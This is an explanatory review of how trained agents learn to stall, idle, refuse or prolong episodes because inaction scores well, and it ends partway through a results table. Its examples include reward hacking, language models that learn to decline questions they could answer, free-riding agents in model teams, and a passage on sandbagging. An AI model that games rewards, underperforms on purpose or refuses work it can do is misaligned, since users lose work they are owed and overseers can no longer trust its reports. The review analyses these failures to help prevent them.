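# Stalling, inaction and episode avoidance as learned strategies in trained agents

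## What learned inaction is and how training can produce it

Learned inaction is the tendency of a trained agent to wait, decline, ask or otherwise avoid an attempt because doing so earned more reward in training than the attempts it was making. The agent may be a game player, a simulated robot or a language model that edits code. A simple example comes from Humanoid, a standard task in which a simulated body with arms and legs should learn to move forward. The environment gives 5 points for every time step in which the body has not fallen. A body that only stands for 1,000 steps therefore collects 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for the effort of balancing, as *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out. The official threshold for solving the task is 6,000 points, according to *ClipUp* (2020), so standing still earns about five sixths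 of the required score. The search method in the 2018 paper did produce bodies that stood still for 1,000 steps. The 5-point bonus is still the default in *LPPG-RL* (2025).

A null action leaves the state of the task unchanged. Waiting is one example, and a command that fails can be another. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that any action whose preconditions do not hold is null, so an agent can keep acting without changing the task. Stalling is spending steps, time or conversation turns without moving the task forward. Episode avoidance is acting so that an attempt does not end, or so that its outcome is never scored or never enters training.

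Agents can score well even when they stall. In *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), an early version of a model that steers simulated road users did well on a speed measure while most of the steered agents stood still. Measuring the share of agents that moved less than 0.1 metres per step revealed this.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by having it attempt tasks and scoring the results. At each step the agent observes a state and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish, and a rollout is the record of its actions and observations. In games and robotics, an episode normally ends when the agent reaches the goal, fails or runs out of steps. With language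 models, by contrast, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that each token (a word or part of one) is an action, and the episode ends when the model emits an end marker or hits a length limit. The policy therefore largely determines how long the episode lasts.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

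G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 that is a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now, and a penalty shrinks in the same way. Language model training nearly always sets γ to 1, so a score at the end of a response counts in full however long the response is.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. In the methods most relevant here, each rollout has an advantage, which is its return minus a baseline. The update makes the rollout's actions more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For a given advantage, the update is the same whether or not the agent made an honest attempt.

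Many current systems take the baseline from other rollouts of the same task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, describe the procedure: sample a group of rollouts, score each, subtract the group's mean and often divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a coding agent gets four tries at one bug. A working fix earns +1, a patch that breaks something earns −1, and leaving the code alone earns 0. (The numbers are invented, and the division is left out.)

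| Rollout | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Broke something | −1 | −0.25 |
| 2 | Broke something | −1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | Broke something | −1 | −0.25 |
| 4 | Changed nothing | 0 | +0.75 |

The mean reward is −0.75, so the update makes changing nothing more likely. If one of the three bad patches had been a working fix, the mean would be −0.25. The fix would have an advantage of +1.25 and the idle rollout +0.25, so training would still push towards idling, though less strongly than towards fixing. With two fixes and one bad patch, the mean would be +0.25 and the idle rollout's advantage would be −0.25, so training would push away from idling.

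When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, none has an advantage over the others, so the policy isn't updated. Li and Shi show this with four attempts at a bug fix that all fail the hidden test and score zero. Four rollouts that all leave the code alone would also produce no update, which is why inaction tends to last once it is established. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this: as the policy puts nearly all its probability on one outcome, the push that training can give it towards any other outcome shrinks at least in proportion to the remaining probability.

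They also observed this in SafeMaze, where a small network can solve a maze to reach a goal worth 1, or walk down a clear passage to a safe square worth 0.4. Hitting a wall or running out of time earns 0. Under two standard algorithms, the policy learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time, although every goal was reachable. The rewards followed the designers' ranking of the outcomes, and a policy that solved most of the mazes would have earned more. Training can therefore produce inaction even when a better policy exists, as long as inaction earns more than what the agent can do early on. The same is probably true of the standing Humanoid, since walking would earn the reward for moving as well as the reward for staying upright.

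### The forms inaction takes

Much learned inaction is a form of reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal wording of its objective but misses the purpose. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) reports a collection of about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) says hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards behaviour that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true objective it stands in for. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the real task measures separately from the reward. One of its examples is close to idling, with a drone that earns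 coverage reward by hovering near users while its battery drains.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from gaps in the environment, though it says the boundary is fuzzy. An agent can exploit either through inaction. The bonus for staying up in Humanoid is a flaw in the reward, while a training pipeline that discards crashed attempts has a gap in the environment. SafeMaze fits neither category well, because its reward was sound but the optimisation failed.

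The simplest form is idling, where the agent stands, waits or issues null actions. Idling is a good strategy when each step survived earns reward, or when training penalizes mistakes and gives no reward to offset the penalties. Li and Shi tested the second condition by keeping a penalty for bad moves and removing all reward for the outcome, and task success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap. Doing nothing is optimal in this case because an agent that takes no steps takes no bad ones. Results varied widely with larger models, so they report the pattern without exact magnitudes. By their argument, penalizing "unproductive steps" to discourage idling has the same defect, since an agent can also avoid that penalty by taking no steps.

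An agent may instead prolong an episode, which helps when ending it brings a large penalty. The simulated player in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025) received a large penalty for each point it lost and only a moderate reward for each point it won. Long rallies carried no penalty, and it settled on blocked returns and defensive lobs. It won 98% of its matches, so an agent can evidently prolong play and still win, at least against simulated opponents that do not adapt. In the video game StarCraft II, early agents lifted their buildings out of the enemy's reach, which kept them from losing.

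Language models can also refuse or answer "I don't know". Declining can score higher than answering when wrong or harmful answers lose points and declining loses none. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. An ideal agent would answer only when it was likely enough to be right. But a model that starts out answering nearly everything, and loses points on balance, drifts during training towards answering nothing.

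A milder way to avoid the task is to ask a clarifying question, which hands the turn back to the user. If the reward depends only on the code or answer the agent delivers, a turn that contains only a question has nothing to penalize. The coding agent Composer learned to do this.

In the last form, the agent does produce a response, but one that is kept out of training because it overruns its length limit, crashes the test program or breaks the required format. This works when the pipeline uses masking, which drops such rollouts from the update. A masked failure doesn't push the policy away from the behavior that produced it, as a counted failure would. Other pipelines count overlong responses. Yang and colleagues describe one method, ThinkPrune, that gives zero reward to any response beyond its token limit, and *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) penalizes malformed or overlong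 answers.

### Behaviour that only resembles it

An agent may do nothing because it is unable to do better. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent must read an access-control file and request permission before it can write to a protected file. If it skips either step, the write reports success but changes nothing. Every method that relied on reward alone ended with zero success because the model never tried reading the access-control file. After a single demonstration, it succeeded on every new task. Its earlier writes had no effect because it didn't know about the missing step, not because it was rewarded for idling.

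An agent can even appear safe because it misunderstands its environment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid worlds from safety research into text for language models. One world contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent does not evade it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible on the hidden safety measure, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

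Justified caution is harder to separate from stalling because training can produce both in the same way. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small language model on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, the model declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and errors fell from 15% to below 2%. Like a stalling agent, it declined because declining scored better. But the designers had chosen the penalty deliberately so that the model would decline when it was likely to be wrong. Whether a refusal is caution or stalling depends on how well the rewards and penalties match the real consequences, which can't be judged from the refusal alone.

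Learned inaction differs from deliberate underperformance on a test, often called sandbagging. A sandbagging agent can do the task but holds back because of what a high score might bring, such as retraining or tighter restrictions. Learned inaction requires no such foresight because the agent gains reward from it during training, so it should appear whether or not anything signals a test. The two may still be linked, as Wang and colleagues review evidence that models that learn to exploit their rewards can go on to strategic noncompliance.

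Finally, an agent can copy inaction from its training data, with no reward involved. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained driving models in a simulator to imitate an expert driver's actions from camera images and speed. In the recordings, a car that had stopped, say at a red light, nearly always stayed stopped the next moment. The models learned a false link between low speed and not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. The researchers call this the inertia problem, and count an episode as a case if the car sits with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before the time limit.

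Such failures grew more common as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced them but did not eliminate them, and *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) still found a few cases after adding a signal trained specifically on stopping and going. Codevilla and colleagues also compared two models that differed only in their random seed, and found that one crashed more while the other kept stopping even when there was no threat. Chance in training can therefore also produce a tendency to stop.

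### Evidence that inaction was learned because it scored well

If reward produced the inaction, the behaviour should increase during training, so testing this requires a measurement from before training. Çağatan and Zhao took such a measurement for reward hacking in general. Their untrained models scored near the minimum and showed none of the gap between visible and hidden reward that appeared after reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues tracked abstention itself during training. With a penalty of 10 for errors, their model declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while it continued to decline more than 95% of the harder ones. Its return to answering the easier puzzles is evidence that it had not merely lost the ability to solve them.

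Changing the reward should also reduce the inaction. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) trained a simulated walker with bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for staying upright, and the default of 1 did best by a wide margin. When the bonus was too large, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and when it was too small, the walker fell forward. *ClipUp* encountered the same standing still on Humanoid, removed the bonus and trained policies that scored above 6,000. In SafeMaze, Arora and colleagues found that the policy almost never took the safe square when its reward was 0.1 and always took it at every tested value from 0.3 up.

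A model's tendency to decline questions has to be changed in training. Mohamadi and colleagues told eleven leading 2025 models in the prompt that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still typically declined less than 1% of the time and answered more than 10% of the questions incorrectly. We therefore can't learn much about how a model's habits arose from seeing it ignore a penalty stated after training.

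The third sign is that inaction concentrates on tasks the agent is likely to fail. In the puzzle experiments, models trained with moderate penalties declined 5 to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60 to 95% of the harder ones. On its own, this is the weakest of the three signs, since inability also shows up mostly on hard tasks. Learned inaction can also occur without it. When the penalty for an error was 20, the model declined every puzzle, including the easy ones, much as the SafeMaze policy always took the safe square. Changing the reward and retraining gives the strongest evidence, because it intervenes on the suspected cause. That experiment is impossible for the stopped cars because their training had no reward to change.

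## Why an agent may prefer not to try

An agent that can either attempt a task or do nothing has three possible returns, one each for success, failure and inaction. Their relative sizes determine the indifference point, which is the chance of success at which trying and idling have the same expected return. An agent not skilled enough to reach that chance scores better on average by staying idle, even if its designers wanted it to try.

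### The indifference point

Call the three returns G_success, G_fail and G_idle, and let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected return of an attempt is

p · G_success + (1 − p) · G_fail

Setting this equal to G_idle and solving for p gives the indifference point:

p* = (G_idle − G_fail) / (G_success − G_fail)

Suppose success returns 10, idling returns −5 (perhaps a penalty for running out of time) and failure returns −10. Trying then beats idling when the probability of success exceeds p* = 5/20 = 0.25. An agent that succeeds half the time expects 0 from trying, which is better than −5. If the designer wants fewer failures and lowers the return for failure to −100, p* rises to 95/110, or about 0.86. The same agent now expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 from trying, so it does better by idling. Even an agent that succeeds 80% of the time expects −12, which is still worse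 than −5.

Multiplying all three returns by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves p* unchanged. A larger reward for success lowers p*, but slowly. With failure at −100, the return for success would have to rise from 10 to 90 to bring p* to 0.5.

The formula can also give a p* below 0 or above 1. If idling returns less than failure, p* is negative, and even an attempt that is certain to fail is better than doing nothing. When idling returns more than success, p* is above 1 and no attempt is worth making. In the penalty-only training that Li and Shi tested, p* is exactly 1, because even a flawless attempt returns only as much as idling.

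The threshold varies across published rewards. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) gave simulated cars a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026), which trains a planner for self-driving cars, uses a reward equal to the share of the route completed if there is no collision, and −1 otherwise. For question answering with a penalty of λ for errors, the formula for the threshold becomes λ/(1 + λ), which C. K. Chow published in 1970.

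| Reward | Success | Idle | Failure | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, mild failure | 10 | −5 | −10 | 0.25 |
| Invented example, severe failure | 10 | −5 | −100 | 0.86 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, one crash and no goal | 1 | 0 | −0.75 | 0.43 |
| *CorrectionPlanner* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Question answering with λ = 4 | 1 | 0 | −4 | 0.80 |
| Li and Shi, penalty alone | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 |

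Moving very slowly can also be a safe alternative. *CorrectionPlanner* warns that a planner might do this to avoid collisions. If a crawling car safely covers 40% of the route, it gets a reward of 0.4. Driving at normal speed then has a higher expected reward only if it succeeds more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% when the alternative is standing still.

### What published driving rewards imply

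Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used this calculation to check rewards from the research literature. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine learning venues when the survey began and some from respected venues that specialize in autonomous driving. They chose 10 for close study, arbitrarily by their own account, and asked the researchers for missing details. Only one of the 10 papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, ending conditions and time step, but nine provided enough information for the calculation.

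For each of the nine reward functions, they compared a car that stays parked, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that reaches its destination. They assumed that any appropriate set of stakeholders would rank the crash last. Under seven of the nine, however, the car that crashed earned a higher return than the parked car. A reward for progress can easily have this effect. If a full route earns 100 points and a crash deducts 20, a car that crashes halfway finishes with 30 points and a parked car with none.

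They then converted the indifference points into kilometres per collision:

km per collision = (p*/(1 − p*) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p*/(1 − p*) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the crashed trip adds half a route. On a 10 km route, the invented reward with p* = 0.86 gives about 68 km per collision. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of American drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplied it by 37 to represent legally drunk drivers of that age.

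Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as that drunk teenager and still score as well as a parked car. Knox and colleagues call the human figures very rough bounds on what American society accepts. They also note that one of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, so real-world standards shouldn't apply to it.

How researchers choose rewards may explain some of this leniency. Researchers on eight of the papers described their design process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent learned to drive satisfactorily. This process might rule out a realistic crash penalty. Suppose trips are 10 km long, and staying parked should be better than driving whenever a car crashes more than once per 100,000 km. If a successful trip returns 10 and staying parked returns −5, a crash would have to return about −150,000.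 With a penalty that large, a car that has barely begun to learn would lose far less by never moving.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to stricter penalties. If the penalty is heavy enough, the algorithm may correctly learn that its current policy is too unsafe to drive, and then get stuck not moving.

### How learning gets stuck

Early in training, an agent's chance of success is usually below p*, the level at which trying and idling score equally on average, so its attempts score worse on average than idling. Training then makes attempts rarer, which gives the agent less practice. Its chance of success can stop improving well before it reaches p*.

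The agent that succeeds half the time when failure returns −100 has an expected return of −45q − 5(1 − q), or −5 − 40q, if it makes an attempt in a fraction q of its episodes. Every reduction in q raises the return but gives the agent less practice, from 90 attempts per 100 episodes at q = 0.9 to only one at q = 0.01. For trying to return more than not trying, the agent must raise its success rate from 50% to above 86%, and it must do so before it stops making attempts.

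Cornelisse and colleagues describe how simulated cars can learn to stop moving before they learn to reach their goals. A car that acts at random is much more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its goal, so most of its early advantages are negative. Training makes the actions that led to them, such as stronger acceleration, less likely, and the cars may learn to stay on the road by freezing. One remedy is to encourage more varied actions early on, so that enough cars reach their goals by chance. Another is to remove crashed cars from the scene without any penalty. Crashing and parking then both return 0, so p* is 0 and any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile, but the reward no longer makes a crash worse than staying parked.

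Their own cars were still penalized but could continue after a collision. A car that crashed once and still reached its goal earned 0.25, while a parked car earned 0. In 10,000 unseen traffic scenes, the trained cars reached 99.8% of their goals. Only 0.14% neither crashed, left the road nor arrived, and that group would include any frozen cars. Moderate penalties therefore need not lead to freezing.

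Language models can stop answering even questions for which their chance of being right is well above p*. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* trained models on a mix of easy and hard trivia questions in which answering every question lost points. On 500 easy questions held out from training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94–97% of the time.

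The penalties on hard questions caused this, because the same network parameters control answering on both kinds. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the probability of answering the easy ones stayed at 1.000 in all three paired runs. Training also included a standard penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its effect weakens at the same rate as the reward signal when answers become rare. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after roughly 6,000 more steps of silence. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, though a shorter run would have ended before the recovery.

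In that work, the designers fixed this by removing the option not to answer during training. The model answers every question and gives its confidence, and the designers apply the confidence threshold only after deployment. In the smaller model, this raised the share of questions above the threshold from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

The training algorithm can also change the threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose that in a group of four rollouts, only one attempts the task. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, that rollout's advantage is about +1.7 if it did better than idling and −1.7 if it did worse, whatever the size of the reward or penalty. When attempts are this rare, training favours them only if they succeed more than half the time. The effective threshold for both invented rewards would then be 0.5, instead of 0.25 and 0.86.

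Knox and colleagues offer two replies to the objection about cars that do not move. Designers can start from a better policy, whose first attempts are already worthwhile, or they can begin with a small collision penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. In the invented example, the return for failure might go from −10 to −30 and then to −100, which moves p* from 0.25 to 0.63 and then to 0.86. The lighter penalty is a temporary aid. The true reward stays fixed because it defines the task, so once the full penalty applies, the best policy is the same as if it had applied from the start.

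They proposed this approach but did not test it. Later work uses similar methods. In *GeCCo* (2025), which trains a legged robot to place its feet correctly, the penalties for wrong contacts start at zero and grow with the difficulty level. The level rises when the robot completes at least 10 stages in an episode and falls when it completes fewer than five, which also lowers the penalties. Li and Shi's results give some support to the first reply. Their most reliable recipe, which kept the outcome reward and included demonstrations of compliant behaviour, consistently achieved high task success with almost no violations.

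### When idling is optimal and when it is a local optimum

Idling is optimal under a reward if no policy available to the agent earns more. It is a local optimum if a better policy exists but small changes to the idle policy do not lead to it. More practice or exploration can help an agent leave a local optimum but cannot make it abandon a policy that is already the best available. The clearest way to show that idling is not optimal is to find another policy that scores higher under the same reward.

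In the game StarCraft II, players mine resources, spend them on workers, buildings and an army, and try to destroy the opponent's buildings. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017), in *StarCraft II*, compared agents trained on wins and losses with agents trained on changes in the game's running score. That score adds up unspent resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Mining raises it and losing units lowers it, but buying a worker leaves it unchanged, because the worker's value replaces the minerals spent. The benefit comes only later, through faster mining.

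Most of the agents trained on the running score kept the initial mining going but built nothing more and did nothing else to develop their position. Neither kind of agent won a game against the easiest built-in opponent. The training updates may have contributed, since they counted the rewards from 40 actions at a time, about 13 seconds of play, and relied on a learned estimate of later rewards.

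The researchers saw the same behaviour in a smaller game that rewarded only the resources collected within a time limit. The best agents of each design averaged between about 3,350 and 3,980, while a novice-level human tester averaged 6,880 and a professional-level player 7,566. Far better policies were possible under this reward, so the agents had settled in a local optimum. Only the best agent of one design learned to produce more workers.

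In financial trading, doing nothing can be the right choice. A market maker posts offers to buy and to sell, and tries to profit from the gap between the two prices. In *JaxMARL-HFT*, Mohl, Li and colleagues (2025) trained market-making agents on a year of Amazon share orders, and the agents learned to trade very rarely. None of the learned strategies made a net profit. They lost about 0.2 ticks on average (a tick is the smallest price step), but still did better than a standard market-making formula.

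Mohl and colleagues conclude that never trading seems optimal under this reward, since it guarantees no losses. They suspect that the simulator made profitable trading harder by cancelling unfilled orders at every step, so the agents lost their place in the queue. Agents whose action set forced them to submit orders at every step did markedly worse. If this diagnosis is right, the simulator needs changing and longer training would not help. But Mohl and colleagues did not rule out that a profitable policy exists.

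Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Inaction a Mistake?*, avoided this uncertainty by using a simulated market simple enough to compute a near-optimal policy. Each trade has a cost, so even that policy does not trade when the signal is weak. They trained 50 agents that differed only in their random seed. Eleven almost never traded in situations where the near-optimal policy did, and gave up more than a tenth of the available gain. These 11 lost 0.356 per step relative to the near-optimal policy, compared with 0.030 for the other 39.

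Correcting one decision at a time would seldom have helped. For about 92% of the missed gain, making the recommended trade and then returning to the agent's usual policy was worse than not trading, because a purchase is profitable only if the agent also handles the position well afterwards. In a version with a noisy signal, the figure was 99.3%, yet replacing the agents' whole decision rule improved all 50 policies. An agent can stay at a local optimum in this way, but the tests do not establish what in training led these agents there.

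Zeng and colleagues used historical Bitcoin prices to test a rule meant to correct inaction. When an agent was very likely to hold its position despite a strong signal, the rule overrode it, took the position the signal favoured and kept that position for an hour. The rule improved 46 of 50 policies in 2025, by an average of 1.35 percentage points a day, but almost entirely because the agents traded less and so had lower trading costs.

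An agent can also fall into inaction after it has learned to do well. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, trained bidders in repeated auctions where any bid below 5 lost and earned nothing. The bidders started with winning bids of around 10 and could improve by bidding closer to that threshold. However, a single overly large update could push nearly all their bids below it. Every return was then zero, which left the simplest algorithm with nothing to learn from.

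With one common type of algorithm and a very small learning rate, all three runs improved substantially, then dropped to almost no reward and stayed there. The bidders kept losing every auction, even though their earlier behavior had earned more, because losing gave them too little information to recover. Limiting the size of each update kept the simplest algorithm at high reward in every run tested, but some runs of the other algorithm still collapsed.

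### Rewards that an idle agent still collects

Any reward that an agent can earn without making an attempt raises G_idle, and therefore p*. The robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) had to move to a position from which it could inspect a target, and it earned a reward at each step for facing the right way. It often rotated on the spot until time ran out, even though running out of time carried a penalty. The researchers found that adding a penalty for staying near the same place for more than three steps in a row was particularly effective at getting the robot moving again.

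An agent in a team can receive reward for a partner's work. Suppose success returns 10 to every member and failure −10, and the partner alone succeeds 60% of the time. An idle member then expects a return of 2. Joining in increases its expected return only if the team's chance of success rises above 60%, so p* is 0.6, or higher if effort is penalized. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this kind of free-riding, in which an agent contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit, among the recurring failures of language-model teams.

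*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes a two-agent system in which one model plans and monitors the reasoning and the other carries it out. After joint training, the second model often gave blank outputs at intermediate steps, which shifted the work to its partner and led to wrong answers. It contributed much less than its partner. The researchers did not find this imbalance in the untrained pair, which suggests that training produced the inaction.

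One remedy, which some systems in the 2026 review attempt, is to credit each agent for the difference its own contribution makes. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) instead trains each agent to prepare for a partner that behaves badly. A free-rider does worst when its partner stops working, so an agent that guards against this has a reason to contribute. In the game the paper analyses, outcomes with a free-rider disappear once this risk aversion exceeds a threshold.

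## Why an agent may keep an episode from ending

When an episode ends, its rewards stop. An agent that receives a positive reward at every step therefore has a reason to delay the end, and an agent that receives a penalty at every step has a reason to hurry it, whether or not it has learned anything about the task.

### What continuing is worth

Suppose every step earns +1 and the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that continues forever has a return of

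1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

A finishing bonus below 100 is then not worth taking. A one-step delay gives the same threshold, since finishing now returns the bonus B and finishing one step later returns 1 + 0.99B, which is larger whenever B is below 100. A deadline doesn't change this if the agent can finish at any time, because it can collect the step rewards until the last moment and then take the bonus. Without discounting, which is the usual setting for language models, one more step always adds 1, so no bonus gives the agent a reason to finish before the limit.

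If each step carries a penalty of 1 instead, continuing forever returns −100, and any ending with a penalty below 100 is better. A bad ending can then return more than a good one. Suppose a goal worth 10 is 50 steps away, and the agent can fall over immediately for a penalty of 20. Walking to the goal incurs 39.5 in discounted step penalties and earns a discounted reward of 6.1, so it returns about −33, while falling over returns −20. Step penalties are a common remedy for stalling, but designers who use them need to check which way of ending the episode carries the smallest penalty.

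### Playing for a tie

An agent can have a reason to delay even if it earns no reward for individual steps. Vinyals and colleagues trained some of their StarCraft II agents only on the result of the full game, which was worth +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game that lasted 30 minutes counted as a tie. The agents played the Terrans, a faction whose buildings can fly. The most successful agent kept its buildings in the air, which made it hard for the easiest built-in opponent to destroy them all before time ran out.

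With these returns, the indifference point is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1), or one half, so a certain tie is better than fighting whenever the chance of winning is lower. Since these agents never won, fighting was worth close to −1. Even an agent good enough to win 45% of its games would average −0.1 per game by fighting.

Discounting adds a second reason to delay. A defeat counts for less the later it comes, so postponing a certain defeat raises the return even if the agent can't last long enough to tie.

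The arithmetic fits the behaviour well, but Vinyals and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the value of a tie. They ran 100 experiments for each agent design, with randomly chosen training settings, and the best agent of one design used the tie strategy. Scoring a tie as a loss would have removed the reason to stall, but an agent that never won would then have earned −1 in every game, and training would have had no difference in outcomes to learn from.

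In a well-known earlier case, a program paused Tetris just before losing. The program had no trained policy, though people sometimes cite it as an example of reinforcement learning. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, recorded himself briefly playing a Nintendo game. The program looked for values in the console's memory that tended to go up as he played, and treated increases in them as progress. It then used an emulator, a simulated console that can save and restore its state, to try many sequences of button presses and keep the ones that scored best. Murphy presented the work at a humorous conference but stressed that it was real.

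In Tetris, the program stacked pieces quickly and never completed a line, probably because placing a piece earns a few points, which counted as progress. When the next piece was about to end the game, the program paused the game and left it paused.

In Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, the same program paused for about a thousand frames when its character was in danger. The pause gave it time to search for a better move. It resumed when one of the randomly generated sequences looked good, and killed three monsters shortly afterwards. Murphy attributes the pausing to some memory values, such as the position in the music, that keep rising while a game is paused. If so, the program was collecting a small reward for every paused frame, much like the agent that earns +1 per step. The search could find this strategy without training because the inputs it had copied from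 Murphy's play included pressing the start button.

### When a classifier supplies the reward

Designers can also create a per-step reward without meaning to. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's recorded actions instead of a reward from the task. A classifier, called the discriminator, estimates the probability D that each state-action pair came from the expert. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher D, while the classifier keeps training to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's.

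The reward is commonly either −ln(1 − D), which is never negative, or ln D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so both favour actions that look like the expert's. When the classifier can't tell the agent from the expert, D is 0.5, and the reward per step is 0.69 under the first formula and −0.69 under the second. The end of the episode implicitly has a value of 0 under either formula. The positive formula therefore produces survival bias, an incentive to prolong episodes, and the negative one produces termination bias, an incentive to end them by any available means.

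*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) shows how survival bias can make a detour score higher than the expert's own path. In its example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back earns almost nothing because the expert never takes it. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the steps in both paths, so the classifier's output D is 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. With the example's base-10 logarithms, these moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48. At a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's path returns 0.77 and the detour 1.06.

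The detour pays for almost any realistic discount factor. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, assume a perfect classifier that gives R for the expert's action and 0 for anything else. Their agent copies the expert until one step before the goal, then alternates forever between a wrong move and a right one. Finishing would earn R. Alternating earns

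0 + γR + 0 + γ³R + … = γR / (1 − γ²)

which is more than R whenever γ exceeds about 0.618. At 0.99 it is nearly 50R. Even a classifier that recognizes every mistake cannot prevent this, because a reward that never goes below zero can't take back what the agent earned on the previous lap.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the classifier with one that always output 0.5 and used it to train Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. With the positive formula, every step earned the same positive reward, so the agent learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Staying upright is a large part of this task, so a bias towards long episodes helps.

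In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern across more than 500,000 trained agents. In five of their ten tasks, episodes varied in length and longer ones went with better behaviour. The positive reward formula did much better than the others on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected for the value of ending an episode. They concluded that the bias towards longer episodes, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

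### Two corrections and their limits

Kostrikov and colleagues correct this by treating the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and letting the classifier learn a reward for being there. If that reward is r per step, ending the episode adds γr/(1 − γ) to the return, or 99r at a discount factor of 0.99. An expert who finishes quickly spends the remaining time in the absorbing state, so the learned reward favors finishing. If the expert instead avoids falling, it doesn't enter that state early, and the learned reward discourages doing so.

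The test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. People provided the demonstrations by controlling the arm in virtual reality. With the positive formula and no correction, the agent completely failed to learn from 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the correction.

Jena and colleagues propose changing the formula instead. Their neutral reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), is positive when the classifier rates a move as more likely to be the expert's and negative when it rates the move as more likely to be the agent's. In the looping example, a wrong move now earns −R, so the alternating agent's return from that point is −R/(1 + γ). This is always negative, while finishing still earns R.

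The comparison of methods used five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only when the agent reaches the goal. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red door counts as a success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent should open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode whether or not the red door is open. In DistShift, the agent must reach a goal without touching lava. Each entry in the table gives the share of 60 episodes that were successful.

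| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
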